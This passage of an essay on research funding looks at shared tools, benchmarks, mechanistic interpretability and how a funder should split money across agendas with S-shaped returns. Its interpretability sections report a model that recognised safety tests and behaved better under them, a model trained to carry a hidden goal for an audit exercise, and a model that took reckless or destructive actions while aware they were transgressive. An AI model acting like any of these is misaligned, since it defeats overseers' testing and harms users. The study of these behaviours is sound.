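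Neural network research would have failed a test of this kind if the funder had demanded a way to train multilayer networks by 1970. So it might make sense to keep a few people working on a field that fails the test, if success would be valuable enough. The funder could also have seen that this field was in better shape than the other two, because by 1962 Rosenblatt had a working machine, a proof that it would learn any classification its weights could represent, and a published list of fifteen unsolved problems.

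Warning signs were visible in the other fields too. Within months of the cold fusion announcement, laboratories were failing to reproduce the result. The title of Whiten's (2001) review, *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, described the trouble with memetics four years before the field's journal closed. A funder could have asked memeticists which of their results other memeticists had used, and compared the answer with what gene-culture researchers could show.

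Such signs can mislead, since nobody in 1965 knew that a good training method existed. Denicoff had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars, but Widrow could at least have told a funder exactly which problem he needed the extra year to solve.

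## What shared tools, datasets and benchmarks add

The engineers who used Widrow's learning rule in telephone modems didn't have to repeat the research behind it. Software, datasets, laboratory materials and standard tests can save effort in the same way, because once one group has made them, others can use them in their own work.

Suppose a software library takes 10 researcher-years to write and saves each user a quarter of a year. It needs 40 users to save as much time as it took to write. With 10 users it saves only two and a half researcher-years, while with 400 it saves 100.

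A shared library can change the shape of the returns curve. If the library takes 10 researcher-years to write and cuts the work per project from one researcher-year to three-quarters of one, a field with R researcher-years available can complete R projects without the library, or (R − 10)/0.75 if it writes the library first.

| Researcher-years available | Projects without the library | Projects with it |
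|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 13 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 400 | 400 | 520 |

Writing the library is worthwhile only for a field with more than 40 researcher-years. Each additional researcher-year adds one project below that threshold and 1.33 projects above it. The marginal return then stays constant unless the field has enough researcher-years to build another tool or users improve the first one.

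A field may have enough researchers to justify writing the library and still not get it. Whoever writes it spends 10 years and saves only a quarter of a year of their own work, so no researcher gains by writing it alone. A funder can pay for it instead, but has to guess how many people will use it. If a new method makes the library obsolete after 25 people have used it, they will have saved 6.25 researcher-years in total, 3.75 fewer than it took to write.

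### Cell lines and engineered mice

The number of people who use a tool is a poor measure of what sharing it adds, because good research attracts users anyway. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying biological materials that changed hands for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) checks, stores and distributes cell lines and microorganisms. It took over three specialised collections in the 1980s and 1990s, two because their host institutions were short of money and one because a senior scientist changed jobs.

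Furman and Stern matched 108 articles that described these materials with 108 similar articles from the same journals, and compared citations before and after the move. Before the move, the articles about the materials already received roughly twice as many citations as the others. The move raised their citations by a further 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical method. The increase was about 40% in the first years and over 125% after ten years.

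Related articles by the same scientists also gained citations, which counts against the possibility that researchers simply switched from one material to a similar one. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%.

Part of the benefit probably came from ATCC's checks. An unusually hardy cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of the cell lines laboratories used in the 1970s, casting doubt on years of cancer research. Checks should matter most when readers are unsure whether to trust a result. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose more for articles in lesser-known journals (116%) than for those in leading ones (70%).

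Furman and Stern also made a rough estimate of the cost per citation. Depositing a material costs up to $10,000. For a typical article from a top biology department, the deposit would bring about 17 more citations over five years, at about $600 each. Funding new research in such a department costs about $2,900 per citation. This comparison covers one more deposit at an existing centre, but a young field may have to set up the centre first.

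Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied a fall in the price of using two kinds of genetic engineering in mice. DuPont controlled the patents on both. Cre-lox lets researchers switch a gene on or off in a particular tissue, and Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics originally had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year. After DuPont made agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, they needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

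Murray and colleagues compared citations to articles about 130 of these mice with those to articles about 2,041 mice that the agreements didn't cover. Citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30%, and the effect grew from 22% in the early years to 43% later. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%), which had been hard to obtain, than for Onco mice (27%), which researchers had already been sharing. Citations rose by 38% among senior authors who had never cited the mouse before, and by a statistically insignificant 13% among those who had.

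These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the agreements. Aghion (2016) reports in *Économie de la science* that when citations to the two groups of mice are allowed to follow different trends, the immediate effect falls to about 15% but then grows by about 5% a year. In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also report that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice, which could have happened if patents had been encouraging people to make them.

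In both cases the tools already existed, so the studies separate the effect of sharing them from that of inventing them. The studies don't show that an additional researcher adds more in a large field than in a small one. Some of the new users presumably gave up other projects, so the gain to science as a whole was smaller than the gain in citations to these materials.

### ImageNet

Benchmarks are among the most important shared tools in machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a predictive benchmark as a combination of a prediction problem, a dataset divided into training and evaluation sets, a measure of performance, and a public ranking. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that benchmarks let well-funded institutions pay for collecting and labelling data that everyone else can use. They also let researchers agree quickly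 on whether a new method is better.

ImageNet contains over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant all five were wrong. The table combines results from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) with the account of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

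| Year | Teams | Winner's error | Deep learning entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | None |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | One, which won |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | Most |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Nearly all |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner's error rate was 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

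All six teams in 2012 had the same photographs, so the dataset alone can't explain that year's jump. The winners, from the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million adjustable weights on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. The runner-up used older methods and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Adding the much larger set of photographs from the rest of ImageNet reduced the Toronto team's error only modestly, from 16.4% to 15.3%.

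Faster hardware wasn't enough either. In 2011, a University of Amsterdam team used a graphics processor to train an older kind of classifier for locating objects in photographs. The team won that part of the contest with an error of 42.5%, and the Toronto network reduced this to 34.2% a year later.

A network of that size needs a great many examples, and training it on ordinary processors would have been impractically slow. If removing any one of the dataset, the processors or the network design would have erased the whole ten-point lead, then each is responsible for all ten points, and it makes no sense to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%. A funder would do better to ask which of the three a field still lacks. Neural networks had their revival more than twenty years before 2009, so by then the field plausibly lacked a large public dataset.

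The contest also changed people's minds about deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many people looked down on it until it produced striking results on a benchmark they understood. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to adopt it without such benchmarks. The number of teams in the contest is consistent with this. The shared dataset did not attract many teams by itself, since the number fell after the first contest and was only six in 2012. But it made the Toronto team's success hard to dismiss, and the number of teams quadrupled after that result.

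### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Structural biologists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. Since 1994 they have also had CASP, a contest held every two years to predict protein shapes. The organisers give teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many of the shapes about as accurately as an experiment could.

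DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. At the $120,000 per structure that Hill and Stein used to estimate the cost of repeated work, determining them again would cost about $20 billion. That is far more than anyone would have spent to find out whether a neural network could predict protein structures. The people who deposited the structures had mostly determined them for other reasons, and DeepMind could use them almost for free.

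But most of the improvement between DeepMind's first AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020 seems to have come from a better design, so the archive doesn't explain why the breakthrough came when it did. On the hardest proteins, the first version scored just under 60 out of 100 and the second scored 87. The archive grew by less than a fifth between the two contests, and rival teams could download the same structures. DeepMind trained the final network for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 or 200 graphics processors, which a well-funded university could have obtained, although the earlier experiments needed more computing power.

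### How benchmarks can mislead a field

A popular dataset can also attract too much of a field's effort. Koch and colleagues studied 26,691 machine-learning papers in 133 areas of research, using the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated dataset use was in each area. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the area's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. After allowing for each area's size and age, it rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, and the median reached 0.60. For example, five datasets used 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 times have a coefficient of 0.50, while five used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times have a coefficient of 0.60.

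That is a modest change, and the increase in concentration was smaller in language research. Some concentration is desirable because a dataset is more useful when many people use it. It is more worrying that in most areas, the majority of papers used datasets that researchers had created for a different task. Convenience may have mattered more than whether the data suited the problem.

*Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) says the public archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, has had a tremendous impact on machine learning, but has also drawn effort towards the few kinds of problem it covered. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks favour deep learning, because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. They argue that this partly explains why other methods faded after about 2014. If researchers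 need a record score to publish in a good journal, small improvements to a proven method are the safest choice.

A benchmark may help a field leave one approach and then make it harder to leave the next. For example, ImageNet helped an unpopular method beat the established ones in 2012, and within two years almost everyone was using it.

Rankings also become less reliable when many people compete on the same questions. Suppose 100 teams enter systems that would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and the test has 1,000 questions. If the teams' errors were independent, the best score would be about 83% by luck alone. With 100,000 questions, it would be about 80.3%. A researcher who tries 100 versions of one system and reports the best has the same problem. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above small gains in rankings, cites evidence that random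 variation between training runs can exceed the gains that papers report. A review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if a high score no longer reflects the ability people wanted to test. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and so do well on any number of similar photographs but fail when the cow is on a beach. CASP is less exposed to these problems because it uses new proteins each time, so a team can't tune its program to shapes that nobody has published.

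### Safety benchmarks

AI safety researchers share software for running tests as well as the tests themselves. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, a free program for testing language models. Such software saves its users mostly the same work whether they are testing if a model deceives people or if it helps with cyberattacks. Its users can therefore come from the whole field, and a field of roughly a thousand people can easily supply the 40 users in the library example, even though a research agenda with 30 people could not.

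A shared benchmark is more useful if its users agree on what it measures. One worry is that safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so developers could appear to improve safety just by building stronger models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested this for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety was close to zero, averaging −0.14 on a measure of misalignment and +0.26 on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). After the study adjusted for capability, the organisation that built a model accounted for about a third of the variation in misalignment rankings and over half in jailbreak rankings. These scores therefore seem to depend partly on how companies build their models, not only on how capable the models are.

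The choice of safety benchmark still matters. The study also compared agent benchmarks with its jailbreak results. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, had a correlation of +0.72 with those results. R-Judge, which tests whether models notice risky behaviour, and InjecAgent, which tests whether they resist instructions hidden in the data they read, had no significant association. The AgentHarm result is less impressive than it looks, because the jailbreak test also measures compliance with harmful requests.

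*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar lack of agreement across a wider set of 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same capability tended to rank models in a similar order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept did not do so consistently. The study doesn't treat this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as fairness or honesty may have several parts that vary independently. If it does, a developer can improve on one test without improving on another, and the field needs several benchmarks for that concept instead of a single shared one.

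Adding the scores together also becomes harder to justify. HELM Safety, a widely used suite, averages the results of five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests exists and accounts for models' answers on one of the five, HarmBench. If no such tendency exists, two models with the same score may refuse different requests.

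A well-made test covers only the situations its designers thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks miss risks that arise when people use AI in new settings or for new tasks. Safety researchers could copy CASP by writing new tasks for each round and keeping them secret until developers had submitted their models, which would prevent developers from tuning a model to the questions. However, CASP's judges can check predictions against a protein's shape as determined by experiment, while nobody has an independent measurement of how safe a model is.

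## Mechanistic interpretability as a test case

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a neural network to find out how it computes its outputs, whereas benchmarks test only its behaviour. If this worked well enough, researchers could tell whether a model behaves safely only because it has recognised a test. The field is also a good place to look for increasing returns because it is only about six years old in its present form, its researchers have given away expensive tools, and several teams have checked whether its most popular method does better than simple ones.

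### Features, circuits and superposition

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. A feature is a property of the input that these numbers represent, such as whether a word is inside quotation marks. A circuit is a group of connected parts of the network that carry out one task.

One well-known circuit helps language models repeat phrases. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. One part of the network has marked "Potter" as a word that came after "Harry". A second part, called an induction head, locates the word with that mark and makes it more likely to come next. Researchers can test this explanation by switching off either part and checking whether the prediction gets worse.

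Features are hard to find because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations instead of its own unit.

A network with two units can represent three features as arrows of length 1 on a page, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is how far the activations point along its arrow, with negative readings treated as zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network recovers the right answer. If the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

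Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely active at the same time. If each of the three is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together less than 1% of the time, but this rises to 50% if each is active half the time.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the features. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and uses these to rebuild an approximation x̂ of the original activations. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

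|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. Researchers do not specify the features in advance; they name them afterwards, based on the texts that activate them.

The second term also distorts the answer. If a feature's true strength is 1, λ is 0.2 and no other feature is active, the value of f that minimises (1 − f)² + 0.2f is 0.9, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature by 10%. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) redesigned the method to reduce problems of this kind. Many other papers proposed variants.

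### From a few circuits to 801 submissions

People looked inside neural networks long before the field had a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's history back to the 1980s. By 2015 researchers had found parts of image networks that detected edges, and units in language networks that tracked brackets and quotation marks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that researchers could explain whole networks as circuits built from understandable features, starting with a network that classified images.

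Work on circuits in language models followed in 2022. That year, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do pack in extra features when those features are rarely active together. In 2023 two groups used sparse autoencoders to extract features from small language models, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them on models with billions of weights. The field had borrowed much of this method, which reduced the setup work. Barez and colleagues point out that it builds directly on decades of research into sparse coding.

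Estimates of the field's size vary widely with the definition and the sources searched. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the academic database Scopus for the term "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found 100 papers on the subject among the 19,800 that five leading AI conferences accepted in 2025. Interpretability of every kind makes up 657 of the 2,328 AI safety papers that three of these conferences have accepted since 2019. *Mechanist* (2026) used a much broader definition and collected about 13,000 papers and research blogs. A scaling exponent estimated for this field could therefore vary widely depending on which count is used.

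The field's own workshop provides a more consistent series. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The 2025 workshop attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno).

Some of the growth comes from AI tools that make papers easier to produce. Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of submissions, and they tended to contain more text that a detector classified as AI-written. But even without single-author papers, submissions rose from about 130 to about 610, so most of the growth has another source.

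Growth has also strained reviewing. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. The detector classified 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both AI-written and other reviews, the AI-written ones gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The best papers seem to have been less affected, since over 90% of those chosen as spotlights contained little or no AI-written text. Still, an extra submission now uses reviewers' time even if it adds nothing to the field.

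### What the shared tools saved

Without shared tools, a student who wants to know how a language model represents dishonesty would have to do four kinds of work before learning anything.

| Work needed | Shared tool | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Record activations and change them mid-computation | TransformerLens | A free software library that does both for many open models |
| Train sparse autoencoders | Gemma Scope | Hundreds of finished autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models |
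| Find out what each feature responds to | Neuronpedia | A website that displays the features a sentence activates |
| Trace how features produce an answer | Anthropic's open circuit-tracing tools | Graphs of the features involved |

TransformerLens dates from 2022, Gemma Scope from 2024 and the circuit-tracing tools from 2025. With these, a student can probably run a first experiment within days. Google DeepMind has already paid to train the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the step a student could least afford.

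Teaching made research in the field easier still. Tutorials take beginners through the standard experiments, and Barez and colleagues published code notebooks that reproduce key findings. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has trained people in mechanistic interpretability among other subjects. A participant in its summer 2024 group co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Training thus produced someone who made the next person's work easier, which is the kind of feedback the S-curve view predicts.

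These tools may go out of date faster than a biologist's materials. Phage researchers could use T1 to T7 for decades, but AI companies replace their models every few months. In one study in the INTERPLAY workshop's *Accepted Papers*, autoencoders trained on a Gemma 2 model were applied to a successor that also handles images, and they reconstructed its activations poorly. Google DeepMind announced a second Gemma Scope in December 2025. Changes in design can also make circuits harder to trace. Barez and colleagues explain that this happens in many recent models because they send each input through a few of their "experts", of which there may be 256 or more. Researchers therefore have to repeat part of the setup work for each generation of models.

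Researchers could test whether the tools made research more valuable by copying Furman and Stern's study of cell lines. They would compare research on models that received free autoencoders with research on similar models that didn't. The comparison would be imperfect because companies mostly release autoencoders for their own models.

The tools also differ in which research they make easier. TransformerLens helps with almost any method, whereas Gemma Scope helps only people who want to use sparse autoencoders. Suppose an autoencoder project takes three months and adds 1 unit of value, while a project with another method takes six months and adds 3. In a year, a researcher can finish four autoencoder projects, which add 4 units, or two of the others, which add 6. Someone who needs publications will choose the four autoencoder projects, even though they add less value.

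### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Autoencoders attracted a great deal of effort. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes them as the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

In March 2025 the same team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, published a test of whether autoencoders were useful. The task was to detect requests for harmful help, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. The simple method was a linear probe, in effect a perceptron trained on labelled examples with the activations as its inputs. The alternative was a probe that could use only a few autoencoder features. The team expected this second probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because with only a few meaningful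 features it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

| Probe | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, using all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit them | Much worse |
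| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted them | Distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe using the rebuilt activations, x̂, also did worse than one using the originals, which suggests that the autoencoders had lost information relevant to the task. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team then removed these differences, which probably helped the linear probe too.

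This is strong evidence about one task, but the task suits linear probes because researchers already knew what to look for and had thousands of labelled examples. Autoencoders should have their biggest advantage when nobody knows what a model might be representing.

Other tests support this result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues added autoencoders to a set of simple methods and got no consistent improvement. They could also find flaws in datasets about as well without the autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data in which the true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet rely on changing autoencoder features to debug a model, partly because a feature can mean different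 things in different contexts.

A feature that people find easy to understand may still not be very useful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested whether more interpretable autoencoders were also better for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders for the same model is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

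These comparisons came late partly because researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, and new designs kept improving on that measure. There were positive results on practical tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour, and that few people had published negative results. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders. They still expected the method to have uses, but speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

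### The pragmatic turn and its critics

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the aim of fully reverse-engineering a network. The team recommended choosing a problem relevant to safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his hopes of complete understanding when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025.

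The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while retesting the model. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They also tried autoencoder features, which did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts.

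Google DeepMind admits that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but the team doubts this. If the team is right, the work was very valuable because it showed that a safety test had stopped working. The Anthropic group behind the work has only five people.

In the same month, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares a circuit from 2022 with his team's recent work. The 2022 circuit explained how a model works out who receives something in sentences such as "John gave a drink to Mary". It had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and left out a large part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly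 similar complexity with about six channels and units.

This is impressive progress, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Gao's team trained new models to have few connections, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the method could be extended to existing models. He also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. One commenter argued that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind.

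The two camps place the field at different points on its returns curve. Gao sees fully understanding small models as groundwork, so he treats a lack of practical results today as weak evidence of how valuable the work will be. Google DeepMind doubts that this groundwork will produce useful results soon enough and thinks an additional researcher would achieve more on practical tasks. Gao names a milestone, a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. It would test his view better if he added a date and the number of people he thinks it needs.

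Practical tests also carry a risk. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability always has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the field will keep the work that won the comparison rather than the work that produced understanding. A field could then abandon groundwork shortly before it became useful, as funders might have done with neural networks in 1970.

### Audits of new models

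Autoencoders are still used despite the criticism. In February 2026 Anthropic reported using them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, together with attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an answer, and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

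A test of behaviour alone could not easily have shown that. But the finding depends on the labels being right, and a label that fits most of the texts that activate a feature may not fit this case. Barez and colleagues add that an autoencoder only approximates the original model. Even if auditors find no features for deception, the model may still have a mechanism for it that the autoencoder missed.

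Regular use also doesn't prove that the methods are worth their cost, because a company that employs interpretability researchers will naturally ask them to help. A fairer test would give two teams the same flawed model but give only one of them interpretability tools. In a similar exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to find it. Google DeepMind thinks highly of the exercise, but notes that the teams could search a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, which real auditors might not have. Barez and colleagues conclude that the link between understanding models and making them safer remains largely untested.

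### Increasing returns or a crowd

An optimist can describe this history as increasing returns followed by a healthy correction. Free tools let hundreds of people run experiments that only a few laboratories could once afford. Because the autoencoders already existed, they were easy to test, and researchers found serious weaknesses in them about a year and a half after the method took off. Memeticists took much longer to face the weaknesses in their own approach. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sees incredible technical progress and a fast-rising number of successes. Autoencoders have also led to discoveries. For example, two MATS participants used them to find features that respond to whether a model has any information about a person or place.

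A pessimist would say that easily available tools drew too many people to one method. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and now feels it learned little in the first six months about their main promise. It believes newcomers can now have a large impact far more easily by studying reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, than by studying autoencoders. This would be expected if too many researchers had joined one popular agenda while very few worked on others.

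The crowding did not reach every part of the field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 140 mechanistic papers on how language models handle syntax and found over 80 methods, with probing and tests of behaviour the most common. Google DeepMind finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Researchers have also tried to give newcomers a wider choice of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by people from more than a dozen companies, universities and non-profit groups, describes what the field must solve before it can deliver many of its benefits.

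The evidence for crowding on autoencoders in 2024 is fairly good, although it relies heavily on the judgement of people who had worked on them. The evidence that value per researcher rose is weaker. The tools clearly raised the number of experiments per researcher, but the most useful result so far came from a very small team with a simple method and early access to a new model. Before 2025, models also showed hardly any sign of recognising tests, so nobody could have studied how to suppress that recognition in a real model. An outside development thus gave researchers better problems at the same time as their numbers grew, as happened with the algorithms that revived quantum computing.

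Counting the papers from each workshop that auditors or other researchers later used could separate these explanations. If the 801 submissions of 2026 led to only as many used papers as the 143 of 2024, the value per submission would have fallen by 82%. For it to have stayed the same, the number of used papers would have to have risen more than fivefold.

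## Whether to concentrate or spread funding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had to decide how many people to keep on autoencoders and how many to move to other work. A funder of a whole field faces the same decision on a larger scale. If returns diminish from the start and all research agendas are equally promising, the funder should divide the money equally among them. But if returns are S-shaped, equal shares may leave every agenda with too little money to get past the early phase, when progress is slow.

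Suppose a funder has 200 units and ten agendas to choose from, none of which has any other money. An agenda that receives x units yields

x² / (x² + 50²)

so 50 units take it halfway to its full value of 1.

| Agendas funded | Units for each | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.14 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.39 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 67 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
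| 1 | 200 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The best plan gives four agendas 50 units each and the other six nothing, although all ten are equally good. An agenda's average return is highest at 50 units, where it is 0.01 per unit. The 200 units can therefore yield at most 2.00, and this plan reaches that limit. Funding three or five agendas loses very little, but funding all ten loses almost a third of the value, and funding only one loses more than half.

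If the budget grows a little, the extra money should go to the same four agendas. When the budget reaches about 224 units, adding a fifth agenda becomes worthwhile, and the funder then has to cut the other four from 56 units each to about 45.

### Choosing one unit at a time

A common rule is to give each unit of money to whichever agenda will gain most from it. In the opening example of two fields, this rule kept the funder out of the field with S-shaped returns. With ten identical S-curves, it leads the funder to concentrate too much instead. The first unit adds 0.0004 wherever it goes. The second adds 0.0012 if it goes to the same agenda but only 0.0004 anywhere else, so it goes to the same one. Even the 200th unit adds slightly more there than it would in an untouched agenda. The funder ends up funding only one agenda, chosen arbitrarily, for a total return of 0.94.

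The rule works better if the funder compares larger sums.

| Size of each step | Final division | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 90, 90, 20 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 60, 60, 60, 20 | 1.91 |
| 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2.00 |

So a funder should ask what each agenda could do with enough money to get through its slow start, rather than with slightly more than it has.

The problem is harder when each agenda has a different curve. In *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, Agrali and Geunes (2009) proved that finding the best way to divide a budget among S-shaped returns is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also gave an exact method for budgets in whole units, which is practical if the budget is not too large.

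In *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, Udell and Boyd (2014) simplify the problem by replacing the slow start of each curve with a straight line from zero to the point where the line just touches the curve. In the example, that point is at 50 units. Marginal returns on the simplified curves never increase, so a computer can easily find the best way to divide funding among them.

When the total budget is the only constraint, the simplified problem has a solution that leaves at most one agenda partway through its slow start. The loss is then at most the widest gap between a curve and its line, which is 0.07 here, however many agendas there are. With 220 units, for instance, this solution gives 50 to each of four agendas and 20 to a fifth, for a total return of 2.14. The best plan gives 55 to each of four agendas and returns 2.19.

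Udell and Boyd also tested a more exact version on the problem of a bidder with a limited budget and 36 goods to bid for. For nearly every good, the best plan was either to bid enough to get past the slow start or not to bid at all. They consider this typical of allocation problems.

Research funders rarely have more than a few dozen agendas to compare, so they could calculate how to divide their money if they knew how each agenda's returns change with funding. They don't know these curves, and this is their main difficulty.

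### Uncertainty about what works

If each agenda has a one-in-four chance of working and otherwise yields nothing, every expected value falls to a quarter of its figure in the first table. Funding four agendas still has the highest expected value, at 0.50. The chance that none of the funded agendas works is 75% with one agenda, 32% with four and 6% with ten. A funder who especially wants to avoid total failure might therefore spread the money over more than four agendas and accept a lower expected value.

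Funders who can't tell which agendas are more promising would get much better results by funding four chosen at random than by splitting the money equally among all of them. They may prefer an equal split because it seems fair, but a lottery is just as fair.

Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, discuss partial lotteries as a response to disagreement among reviewers. They cite an analysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health in which reviewers' scores identified the best 2% of proposals but barely predicted success among those between the top 2% and the top 20%. This is a good reason not to put all the funding into one agenda that reviewers slightly prefer, but it is weaker evidence against giving a large share to an agenda that is clearly ahead.

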